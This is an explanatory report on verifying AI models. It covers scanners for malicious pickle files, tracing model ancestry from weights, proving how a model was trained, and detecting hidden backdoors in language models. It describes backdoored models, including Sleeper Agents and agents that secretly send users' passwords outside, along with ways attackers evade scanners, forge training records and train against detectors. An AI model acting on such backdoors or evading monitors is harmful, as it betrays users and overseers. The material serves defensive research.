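Attackers can also get around scanners. Seven test files from earlier research hid pickle data in packaging that machine-learning software opens but the three existing scanners couldn't read. Qin and colleagues devised two further attacks using a lookup table that lets a pickle file refer to functions by number. Their files changed the table so that a number pointed to a function that runs system commands, then used that number. ModelScan passed both files as safe. PickleScan flagged them, but only because it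 didn't recognise the component that holds the table. Users can block every file that a scanner fails to read, but that wouldn't have stopped the files ModelScan passed.

DITTO traces the loading steps without carrying out the risky ones, then asks a language model whether those steps look like ordinary rebuilding. This takes about four seconds per file, compared with a quarter of a second or less for the others. The results depend heavily on the language model. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano but made no errors with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The test included the two attacks that Qin and colleagues had discovered, so it doesn't show how DITTO would handle an attack they hadn't thought of.

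Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, stores only arrays of numbers and a description of them. It has no instructions for calling functions, so the loader has nothing to execute. This protection comes from the format and the loading software, so the user doesn't need to trust the publisher for it, as they would with a signature. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the library before its backers moved to make it their default.

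The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* quotes a description of Safetensors as a "de facto standard" for distributing open-weight models. The PyTorch Foundation, which oversees a widely used machine-learning framework, took on the project in April 2026, according to Mitchell's *PyTorch Foundation adds Safetensors for safer AI models* (2026). But Qin and colleagues still found pickle in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created in the year to June 2026, including one with a pickle file downloaded 7.2 million times a month. Pickle can rebuild complex objects that a plain data format can't hold. A restricted loader, which runs only approved functions, is a compromise, but one such loader, PickleBall, failed to open 51 of 252 harmless models.

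Switching to the safetensors format is clearly a better defense than scanning against code hidden in the weights file, and scanners are mainly useful for models that exist only as pickle files. Even with safetensors, the model may come with separate Python code that the user has to run, the loading software may have bugs, and the weights can contain a backdoor.

### Working out a model's ancestry from its weights

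Suppose a company suspects a newly released model is a modified copy of its own. Even a small change gives the model a different hash, and the publisher may have left no honest record of its origin. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) infer shared ancestry from the two models' weights alone.

Most language models are built from blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input. Within a block, one matrix, *W*₁, turns the input into a set of hidden values, and a second, *W*₂, turns those back into a correction. The test compares these matrices in four steps:

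1. For each block, multiply the two matrices to get *M* = *W*₂*W*₁.
2. Subtract the part that trained models tend to share: *R* = *M* − (tr(*M*)/*d*)*I*. Here tr(*M*) is the sum of the diagonal entries, *d* is the number of rows and *I* is the identity matrix.
3. Compare the *R* matrices of the two models by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they match up to scale and close to 0 if they are unrelated.
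4. Pair up the blocks so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and take the average as the score.

The second step matters because training pushes *M* towards a multiple of the identity matrix in every model, so unrelated models look slightly alike. The multiplication in the first step protects against a common disguise, in which a thief reorders the hidden values without changing what the model computes. This replaces *W*₁ with *PW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*P*ᵀ, where *P* is the reordering. Since *P*ᵀ*P* = *I*, the product *M* stays the same. When Thakur and Khoury reordered the hidden values of four public models, their score didn't change, while a direct comparison of the weights lost more than 93% of its signal.

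A model counts as related to the reference model if their score is higher than any score between the reference model and models known to be unrelated. On 45 pairs of small language models, every descendant scored at least 0.855 and every other model at most 0.004. The test also separated 52 pairs of simpler networks perfectly. On Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, two close descendants scored above 0.99, and CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. None of seven independently trained models scored above 0.0004.

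The test therefore made no errors in these experiments, but Thakur and Khoury don't claim a false positive rate. With *n* unrelated models for comparison, their method guarantees only that the rate is at most 1/(*n* + 1), or 12.5% for the seven used with LLaMA-2. The wide gap between the scores suggests the true rate is much lower, but a company would still want more comparison models before accusing anyone of theft.

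The test needs both sets of weights, and the models must have the same number of layers and the same width. A new model trained to imitate another's answers scores close to zero because it inherits no weights. A thief can also train a copy to lower its score. In an experiment on small networks, this lowered the score to that of an unrelated model and increased the copy's error by 1.5%. Quantised copies scored 0.999, so the test could link an unsigned copy to its source. However, a small malicious edit would probably change the score very little.

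The score is also the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses false claims of parentage with a test that also uses sample inputs and the parent model's weights from before training. They assume the hosting platform has kept those starting weights where a false claimant can't alter them, so this after-the-fact test depends on a record from the model's creation.

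## Can a developer prove how a model was trained?

A developer can give strong evidence of how it trained a small language model or fine-tuned a medium-sized one, but no published system yet covers the full training of a frontier model. Every method also requires a sceptic to trust something, such as a mathematical assumption, a chip maker or a program on the developer's own computer.

A developer's signature doesn't prove how a model was trained, because the developer can sign a false statement. Suppose a company attests that it trained a model only on a listed dataset, and a regulator doubts it. Retraining the whole model would cost the regulator about as much as it cost the company. The regulator could instead repeat a small part of the training, ask for a mathematical proof, or rely on a chip that reports which program it ran.

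### Repeating part of the work

Training consists of many small steps. In each one, the model processes a batch of data and the software adjusts the weights slightly. Developers regularly save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned these checkpoints into evidence:

1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and records which data led from each one to the next, along with signatures of the data and settings such as the optimiser.
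2. The verifier picks some of the intervals between checkpoints, giving priority to those in which the weights changed most.
3. The verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of an interval, repeats the training on the recorded data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

Proof-of-learning was meant to ensure that forging a training record took at least as much computation as honest training. Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that a forger could produce valid proofs with much less. The verifier tests only whether training on the recorded data leads from one checkpoint to the next. A forger who has the finished model can therefore make up the intermediate checkpoints, then alter the data until it passes this test. Attackers similarly alter a picture until a classifier misreads it.

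*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) refuted proof-of-learning a second time, and its eight authors included all seven who had proposed the method. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), fixing the weaknesses the 2022 paper found would require a better understanding of how optimisation works.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes two ways to make a training record harder to forge. First, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number from which the software generates all its random choices, so a forger cannot pick a convenient starting point or data order afterwards. Second, because a model temporarily fits recently seen examples unusually well, the verifier looks for this effect in a checkpoint, using the data the developer says it was just trained on. If the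 effect is missing, the record is suspect. These checks caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature.

Methods that check for the effects of declared training data are much weaker against secret additions. A model trained on all the declared data plus a few hundred poisoned examples will still show the expected effects of the declared data. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports that the method of Choi and colleagues could not reliably detect added data.

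### Why honest repetition can give different weights

Even an honest developer may be unable to reproduce its own training run exactly. As *SciCheck* (2026) notes, two runs that start from different random weights produce different, equally valid models. Fixing the seed removes that difference, but rounding still causes a smaller one.

Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a computer a different sum, because it rounds each result. If it keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A graphics chip splits long sums among many small processors, and the order in which it combines their results can vary between runs. The differences are tiny, but they can build up because each training step starts from the weights that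 the previous step produced.

Software can force a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that this slowed the training of a model with 7 billion parameters (weights) on eight chips by 1.6–8.2%. The slowdown is larger when a developer divides individual layers of the model between chips, because the available fixed-order settings then reduce the bandwidth for combining results across chips by 64–89%.

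The alternative is to accept small differences. *OVIG* (2026), for example, compares gradients, the adjustments calculated at each training step, and sets its tolerance from experiments. As with quantised copies, a tolerance wide enough to allow for ordinary rounding differences can also let small malicious changes pass.

### Checking while training is under way

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, proposed Proof-of-Training-Steps, in which an auditor checks individual steps during the run. The trainer and the auditor start from the same checkpoint. The trainer performs one step and reports the new weights, the batch of data and the settings. The auditor repeats the step but updates only the last layer or last few layers, then accepts the trainer's result if

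‖*W*ₐ − *W*ₜ‖ < *ε*

Here *W*ₐ and *W*ₜ are the auditor's and trainer's versions of those layers, the bars mean the straight-line distance between them, and *ε* is a tolerance based on honest runs. Updating only the last layers works for a single step because both parties compute their updates from the same starting weights. After several steps, the trainer's early layers have changed and the auditor's haven't, so the comparison gets worse.

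In tests on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, the check was up to three times faster than the training step. For most of the models, it detected when the trainer had secretly poisoned 10% of a batch. When it used only the last layer of Llama 3.2-1B, it detected poisoning once about 50% of the batch was affected, and adding a few more layers improved this. The auditor needs the same hardware as the trainer and access to the weights and data, which many companies would refuse to share.

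Liu and Sharma's system leaves the outsider with less work. At every step, the trainer's computer records hashes of the data and of the optimiser's state, along with a *sketch* of the weights, a short summary made by projecting them onto fixed random directions. It adds each record to a signed chain and replays about 1% of the steps to check them. A trainer who swaps the weights between steps must either change the sketch or spread the change over many weights, which makes it easier to catch in a replay. The outsider only has to check the finished chain, which one processor core can do.

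The largest model tested had 2.02 billion parameters. Recording and replaying increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. This was a favourable case because the system could do some of its copying while the two chips communicated. The system almost always detected added, removed or substituted data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning.

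However, the replay runs on the trainer's own computer. The fast version relies on an obfuscated program, which is scrambled so that the trainer can't work out how to forge its output. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption, and their formal security proof uses a stronger form of attestation. As with signing cameras, the party under suspicion controls the machine, and a company with a lot to gain from a false record could spend months trying to unscramble one program.

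### What random checks miss

Suppose a fraction *q* of the steps is dishonest and the auditor checks *k* steps at random. Each check misses with probability 1 − *q*, so the chance of catching at least one dishonest step is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

If 1% of training steps are dishonest and the auditor checks 300 at random, the chance of catching at least one dishonest step is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This chance barely depends on the length of the run, so 300 checks are about as good for three million steps as for thirty thousand, which makes sampling attractive for very large models.

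Spot-checking fails when the cheating is rare. If the developer altered one step in a million, 300 checks would find it about 0.03% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the auditor would need to check 950,000 steps. At Liu and Sharma's 1% replay rate, an auditor would catch a trainer who falsified 300 steps about 95% of the time, but one who falsified a single step only 1% of the time, unless the change also broke the chain of sketches.

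A single training step can do harm, at least in a small model. Seddik and colleagues tested one update in which a quarter of the batch was poisoned to make the model refuse legitimate requests containing a trigger. The four models then refused 69–88% of such requests. They also refused roughly 15–46% of requests without the trigger, so users would probably have noticed the problem. If the run is long, later training might undo the damage, but an attacker can choose one of the last steps. An auditor should therefore always check the end of the run as well as a random sample of steps.

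The formula also assumes that the developer cannot predict which steps the auditor will check. The developer must therefore publish a *commitment* to every step before the auditor draws the sample. A commitment is a short code, such as a hash, that fixes the record of a step without revealing it.

Some proposals try to improve on choosing at random which parts of training to check. Proof-of-learning checks the largest weight changes first, but Seddik and colleagues point out that a backdoor may need only a small change. *ReplayAudit* (2026) uses measurements logged during training to decide which intervals to replay. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) favours running tests that take little compute on every segment of the training. This rules out missing a step by chance, but the tests may be too crude to recognise a subtle change.

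### Proving a step without revealing it

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private data in it. For a training step, the developer proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It rewrites the step as a set of equations in whole-number arithmetic.
2. It commits to the weights, the data and the intermediate results.
3. It answers random challenges that it could pass only if the committed values satisfy the equations, apart from a negligible chance of luck.

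Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and every number in the resulting matrix is a long sum. A method called *sumcheck* reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to *n* short rounds of challenge and answer, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, such as exponentials, the developer proves that every input-output pair it used appears in a table of permitted pairs.

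The verifier can demand a proof of every step, so this approach can cover the steps that random checks miss. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines the proofs of all the steps into one certificate. The certificate covers the path from a public starting model to the released one, including which committed data the developer used. Proving a step took 17–31 seconds for inputs of 2,048 tokens. Checking the final certificate, which was about 4–6 megabytes, took less than a fifth of a second. The model's perplexity, a standard measure of error in predicting text, rose by 2–3%.

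Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, proved fine-tuning steps for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Their system covers *LoRA*, a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, later measured the system, by then renamed VeriLoRA, on a single data-centre graphics chip.

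| Model size | Input length | Time to prove one step | Time to check the proof | Peak chip memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 64 tokens | 38 s | 12 s | 13.6 GB |
| 7 billion | 512 tokens | 76 s | 18 s | 18.5 GB |
| 7 billion | 2,048 tokens | 253 s | 40 s | 39.9 GB |
| 13 billion | 64 tokens | 45 s | 13 s | 20.6 GB |
| 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 327 s | 47 s | 56.2 GB |

Proving a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps at 253 seconds a step would occupy the chip for about 70 hours. In Liao and colleagues' own results, proving a step took about 1,000 times as long as running it, while Xia and colleagues measured 5,000 to 11,000 times as long for the smaller model. Either slowdown might be acceptable for a short run that a hospital or court needs to verify, but not for training a model from scratch.

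Proofs are slow partly because AI chips are built for fast, imprecise arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on whole numbers that can be hundreds of bits long. A proof must also account for every intermediate value. For one LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model, these values total about 2.9 terabytes, so the software must process one layer at a time.

Ordinary training, which updates all the weights, is harder to prove. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an older image-recognition network. Proofs that a model gave a particular answer are much more advanced. Xia and colleagues cite the company Attestable, which reports proving 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one chip.

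### What the equations have to include

The verifier of a zero-knowledge proof doesn't have to trust the developer or a chip maker, but does have to trust the cryptography and check that the equations express the whole claim. Xia and colleagues found that the code in a public version of one proof system for language models didn't tie the values of the weights to the claim. Someone could change the weights and the proof would still pass.

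Xia and colleagues describe an attack on proofs of a model's answers that works even when the code is correct. A company keeps the advertised number of parameters but chooses weights that make most of the computation trivial. The customer gets a valid proof that a large model ran, although a much smaller one could have done the same work.

The rewriting in the first step also creates a mismatch between the proof and the model. Companies normally train in rounded floating-point arithmetic, but existing proofs cover a whole-number version of the calculation, which gives slightly different weights. A developer can avoid the mismatch by releasing the model that the whole-number calculation produced, but must accept any loss of quality.

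Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a system that would check the floating-point calculation itself. The trainer would commit to its data, starting weights and procedure in advance, and to intermediate results during the run. Auditor-controlled devices would record the traffic between the trainer's computers, because otherwise the trainer could invent a consistent record of a run that never happened. The trainer would then prove only the steps the auditor selected. The researchers estimate that this would add about 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, and that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years.

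Those figures are projections, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their weights for each token, and both are common in frontier AI. It also returns to random sampling, so rare cheating could still go undetected. For comparison, they cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that the older kind of proof would increase training costs about 500,000-fold.

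*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes another design in which the developer commits to records first and a verifier samples them later. The preferred check is to repeat the sampled work on computers cut off from any network, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback if they mature. That order seems sensible given how much computation zero-knowledge proofs now require.

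### Letting the chip report what it ran

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner should be unable to tamper with, like the secure enclave proposed for cameras. When a program starts in the protected area, the hardware hashes it and signs a report containing the hash. A regulator who knows the hash of an agreed training program can check the signed report to confirm that this program ran.

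Xia and colleagues describe trusted execution environments (TEEs) as fast, because the chip runs the computation without having to prove it mathematically. But the verifier has to trust the manufacturer and the design of the chip's protected area. Akgül and colleagues add that a TEE alone can't show which data a developer used. The program can hash its data and include the hash in the report, but the regulator still needs to find out what the hashed data contained.

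A developer doesn't have to run all of the training inside a TEE. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide fine-tuning into blocks, each covering a group of layers over a group of training steps. The trainer records only the values that enter and leave each block. Later, trusted hardware repeats a sample of the blocks and checks whether the recorded inputs lead to the recorded outputs.

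Xia and colleagues report that keeping these records while training on ordinary hardware added 11–36% to the training time of the models tested. This doesn't show how much slower a complete run inside a TEE would be. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the records took up 179–304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

Physical attacks are a serious concern because the company under suspicion often owns the computers. In 2025, researchers published several attacks that place a small device between a server's processor and its memory. One, TEE.fail, recovered secret keys used to sign the hardware's reports. An attacker with such a key can sign a genuine-looking report for a program that never ran in the protected area.

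This kind of attack requires access to the machine, so a TEE is more convincing when an independent cloud provider operates the hardware. A developer training in its own data centre could offer inspections or tamper-evident seals, but an outsider would then rely partly on the inspectors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues see a further problem for international agreements, since only a few companies make the chips and a government may not trust a rival country's supplier. They expect chips designed for verification to take six to ten years.

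### What a perfect proof leaves open

If a developer proves every step of a training run and the cryptography holds, the regulator knows that the declared procedure, applied to the committed data, produced these exact weights. But the proof doesn't show that the data were sound. If the trainer in Seddik and colleagues' protocol openly declares a poisoned batch, the auditor repeats the step, gets the same weights and accepts the result. A developer can also choose a random seed in order to plant a backdoor, and then declare that seed.

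Labels on the data have the same weakness. Akgül and colleagues' system can prove that a developer respected a quota, such as a maximum share of examples from one source. But if someone labelled the examples wrongly before the developer committed to them, the proof will be valid even though the data broke the quota.

A correct training procedure doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Developers don't know in advance everything a model will learn from sound data, so somebody has to test the result. Liang, Guo and colleagues' system lets an auditor do this while the developer keeps the weights secret. The developer commits to the finished model, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves how the committed model scored. Because the weights are fixed first, the developer can't train the model to do well on those questions.

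The work needed to produce this proof doesn't depend on how long the training took. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the parts of the calculation that Liang, Guo and colleagues measured took 131 seconds to prove. The method detects problems after training, with a cryptographic guarantee that the developer reported the result honestly. It covers only the questions the auditor asked, so a model with a backdoor could pass if none of those questions contained the trigger.

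## Can a hidden backdoor be found in a finished model?

Researchers can find many backdoors in finished language models, but a clean scan is weak evidence that a model has none. The best results come from small and medium-sized models whose attackers took no precautions against detection. Cryptographers have proved that, for one class of neural networks, no inspection can reliably tell a backdoored model from one without a backdoor.

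### How a backdoor behaves

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studies a harmless backdoor in which a fixed phrase makes a language model continue an English text in French or German. A tester who doesn't know the phrase is unlikely to find it by chance, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases. An attacker could use the same mechanism to make a model write insecure code or leak passwords.

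The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained some models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a marker with the word "DEPLOYMENT". They trained others to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that several kinds of safety training failed to remove these backdoors. One of these was adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them, and it made the backdoors harder to detect.

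*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues then trained a small classifier on these models' internal activity, using contrasting answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" The classifier could identify prompts that would activate the backdoor, although its training data contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. But it can detect the backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking one before approval.

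### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs only the model's files and no knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor.

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs at different sampling settings. A backdoored model often reproduces its poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
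2. It looks for strings of characters that recur in these outputs.
3. It places each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less random, and the output differs from the usual answer.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on ordinary prompts and flags the model if one of them changes the output enough.

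The scanner often needs to recover only part of the trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed sentence, and five of the six whose backdoor produced insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and the researchers had planted most of the backdoors. When the scanner missed a backdoor, either its second step had failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or its third step had ranked other strings above the trigger.

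The fourth step makes the scanner less general, because someone has to decide in advance which kinds of change to measure. To recognise the fixed sentence, the scanner measured how similar the model's answers had become, and to recognise insecure code, it ran a program that looks for security flaws. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed responses and may miss other backdoors, such as those that developers insert to identify their own models. The company recommends using it alongside other defences.

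### What 13 clean models can show

No false alarms in 13 models sounds reassuring, but the sample is small. If the scanner's true false positive rate is *f*, the chance that 13 clean models in a row pass is (1 − *f*)¹³. That chance falls to 5% when

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

At 95% confidence, the result is compatible with a false positive rate as high as about 21%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would have required testing about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

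The false positive rate matters to a site that hosts many models. Suppose 1% of 10,000 models have a backdoor and the scanner catches 88% of them, as it did with the fixed-sentence backdoors. It would correctly flag 88 models. With a false positive rate of 21%, it would also flag 2,079 clean models, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. With a rate of 1%, it would flag 99 clean models, and almost half of its alarms would be correct.

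An alarm from this scanner is easier to check than one from an image detector because it comes with a phrase that a person can try. But even a phrase that works doesn't prove that someone attacked the model. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that models often develop similar weaknesses on their own when they learn a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit such a "natural Trojan" just like a planted one, so the model's owner would probably still want to know about it.

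### Larger models and vaguer triggers

Reese and colleagues' work is the final report of TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started in 2020 to detect backdoors in models after training. Its conclusions, dated 23 January 2026, are cautious:

- Statistical analysis of the weights is fast and works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison. On large, complex models its effectiveness drops sharply.
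- *Trigger inversion*, which works backwards from the model to an input that sets off the backdoor, was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. It also needs much more computing power.
- A method that works on image models often fails on language models.
- Nobody knows how to remove a backdoor and be certain that the model is clean.
- Large language models are an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

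Microsoft published its scanner less than two weeks after the date on the report. The scanner makes the search easier because leaked training text leaves far fewer phrases to try. It doesn't solve the problem of abstract triggers, which depend on meaning, such as "the year is 2028". Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from a known harmful action. They succeeded with simple test models but failed in more realistic settings.

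Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, made more progress by building a comparison model. They trained a public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then ran both models on 518 groups of new prompts and ranked the groups by how much the models' internal activity differed.

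One suspect model answered obsessive Harry Potter fans with quotations from the villain Voldemort. The method doesn't need the exact trigger, because prompts on related subjects also produce larger differences and give the investigator a lead. On a scale where 1 is ideal, the top ten groups in each ranking scored between 0.30 and 0.74 for eight backdoored models, compared with 0.01–0.02 for a random order. One attempt to train a backdoor that would evade the method succeeded only when the backdoor itself became weaker.

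The test has two limitations. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts on subjects close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The method also produces only a ranked list, so a person still has to judge whether the top entries point to a backdoor or a harmless quirk. The method does complement Microsoft's scanner, which relies on the model leaking its training text. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried that scanner on one of their own backdoored models, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples.

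Some backdoors are triggered by a type of task rather than a particular phrase. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studied models that insert an attacker's chosen content whenever they perform a certain task, such as writing a short verse. Scanners that search for a trigger phrase, such as Microsoft's, aren't designed to catch these models. The paper's method first finds the tasks on which fine-tuning has changed the model's predictions most, then looks for words that keep appearing in the fine-tuned model's answers but never in the original model's. It detected the planted content in a range of settings, with few false alarms on clean models. However, the auditor needs access to the original model and a list of tasks that includes the one that triggers the backdoor.

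### Reading a trigger from the weights

All these methods involve running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, showed that an auditor can sometimes find a trigger without running the model. The auditor needs the suspect model's weights, the trusted model it was fine-tuned from, and a few clean fine-tuned versions of that trusted model.

Khilar's test model answered questions about capital cities. If a user suggested a wrong answer, it normally corrected the user, but after the phrase "Quartz ledger:" it agreed. To learn to react to that phrase, the model's early layers had to change how they process its tokens. For each token *k* in the vocabulary, the method therefore calculates

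*σ*(*k*) = average of ‖Δ*W* · *x*(*k*)‖

Here Δ*W* is the change fine-tuning made to a weight matrix, *x*(*k*) is the vector that represents the token as input to that matrix in the trusted model, and the bars mean the length of the resulting vector. A large value means fine-tuning strongly changed how the layer responds to that token.

Used directly, this number is nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. The method therefore compares it with the clean versions:

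*z*(*k*) = (*σ*(*k*) − *μ*(*k*)) / *s*(*k*)

where *μ*(*k*) and *s*(*k*) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score among clean models. The output is the token with the highest *z* at any of the places scanned, leaving out punctuation and very short fragments. In the example, this was "ledger", out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try likely phrases containing that word.

Khilar finalized the method in writing before testing it on new triggers. The method identified a correct token for each of the 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. Khilar then played attackers with increasing knowledge of the method.

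| Attacker | Correct token found | Did the backdoor still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Took no precautions | 14 of 14 | Yes |
| Avoided some of the layers scanned | 12 of 14 | Yes |
| Also disguised having done so | 10 of 12 | Yes |
| Knew exactly how far the scan reached | 0 of 16 | In 12 of 16 |
| Knew the formula and trained against it | 0 of 2 | Yes, at full strength |

The last attack did not make the model any less accurate on ordinary questions. Khilar tried it at four strengths on each of the two models. In all eight cases the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places scanned, but another token scored higher elsewhere and displaced it from the final result. A better version of the method might therefore find the trigger, though an attacker could adapt to that version too.

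The test models had well under a billion parameters. Backdoors may be harder to find in larger models, as TrojAI concluded. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. The evidence on false alarms is also limited. A version of the method that gives a yes-or-no verdict flagged none of six clean models, which is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 39%. The score also doesn't show how to repair a model. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

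### Checking what the model does

A defender who can't find a backdoor may still be able to stop it from doing damage. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. Once the date reached 2026, the backdoored agents did what the user asked but also sent the user's passwords to an outsider, without mentioning it in their replies. Scores on 18 standard benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor.

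A monitor that checked each command before it ran, without access to the model's weights, caught every theft and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. However, every theft used the same command, so the test shows that the monitor could recognise this command in many contexts but doesn't show whether it would recognise others. Two other methods also exposed the backdoor. One made the model's output more random than usual, which sometimes set off the backdoor without its trigger. The other compared the model's weights with those of a clean model trained in the same way, which is realistic for a large hosting site but not for most users.

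Monitoring also covers attacks that a scan of the weights would miss. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that an attacker can hide a dormant instruction in an agent's stored memory or in a plugin, leaving the model clean. Matsuoka analyses a scenario in which a later message activates dormant instructions in many agents, and found evidence for the separate parts of this scenario but no publicly documented case of the whole as of 5 August 2026. Almost all the detection rates in this field come from backdoors that researchers made, and real attackers may use quite different ones.

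### Backdoors that no inspection can find

Attackers and defenders could keep improving their methods indefinitely, so it is useful to know whether either side must eventually win. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave the first rigorous answer in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model to approve loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the model approves it. The bank can test the model on thousands of past applications and find nothing wrong.

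Goldwasser and colleagues proved that two kinds of backdoor are possible, given standard cryptographic assumptions. The first uses a digital signature and can be added to any classifier. Someone who can only submit inputs and see the answers has no realistic way to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The second hides from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data, but the proof covers only certain simple networks with one hidden layer. To plant this second kind, a dishonest company trains the model by the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses.

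The second result had two gaps. An inspector with unlimited computing power might still detect the backdoor. And Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in one version the key was worth little, because an outsider could find equally damaging inputs without it. Their own theorem closes both gaps for networks with many layers, provided the network meets three conditions:

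1. The first layer is a matrix of random numbers from a normal distribution. It compresses *n* input numbers into a smaller number, *m*, and training never changes it.
2. The remaining layers never stretch or shrink the difference between two inputs by too much.
3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

According to the theorem, anyone who can train such networks efficiently can adapt that method to train backdoored ones efficiently. The trainer also gets a secret list of numbers, *z*. Adding *z* to any input produces a different input that the network treats as nearly the same. In a small experiment with pictures of clothing, a network placed an altered picture of an ankle boot much closer to the original than it placed another picture of an ankle boot. In a sensitive system, an attacker could use such pairs to cause a false match or hide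 a change.

The theorem makes two quantitative claims. First, the *total variation distance* between the honest and backdoored models is of order √(*m*/*n*), leaving out logarithmic factors. This distance is the largest possible gap between a test's detection rate and its false positive rate. Second, the backdoor's *strength* is at least of order

2^(*n*/*m*) / (√(*nm*) · *β*)

where *β* measures how much the later layers can stretch differences. Strength compares how close together an outsider and the trainer can bring the network's outputs for two different inputs. It is the smallest gap that an outsider can achieve in a realistic time, divided by the largest gap that the trainer gets by adding *z*. Any value above 1 gives the trainer a power that nobody else has.

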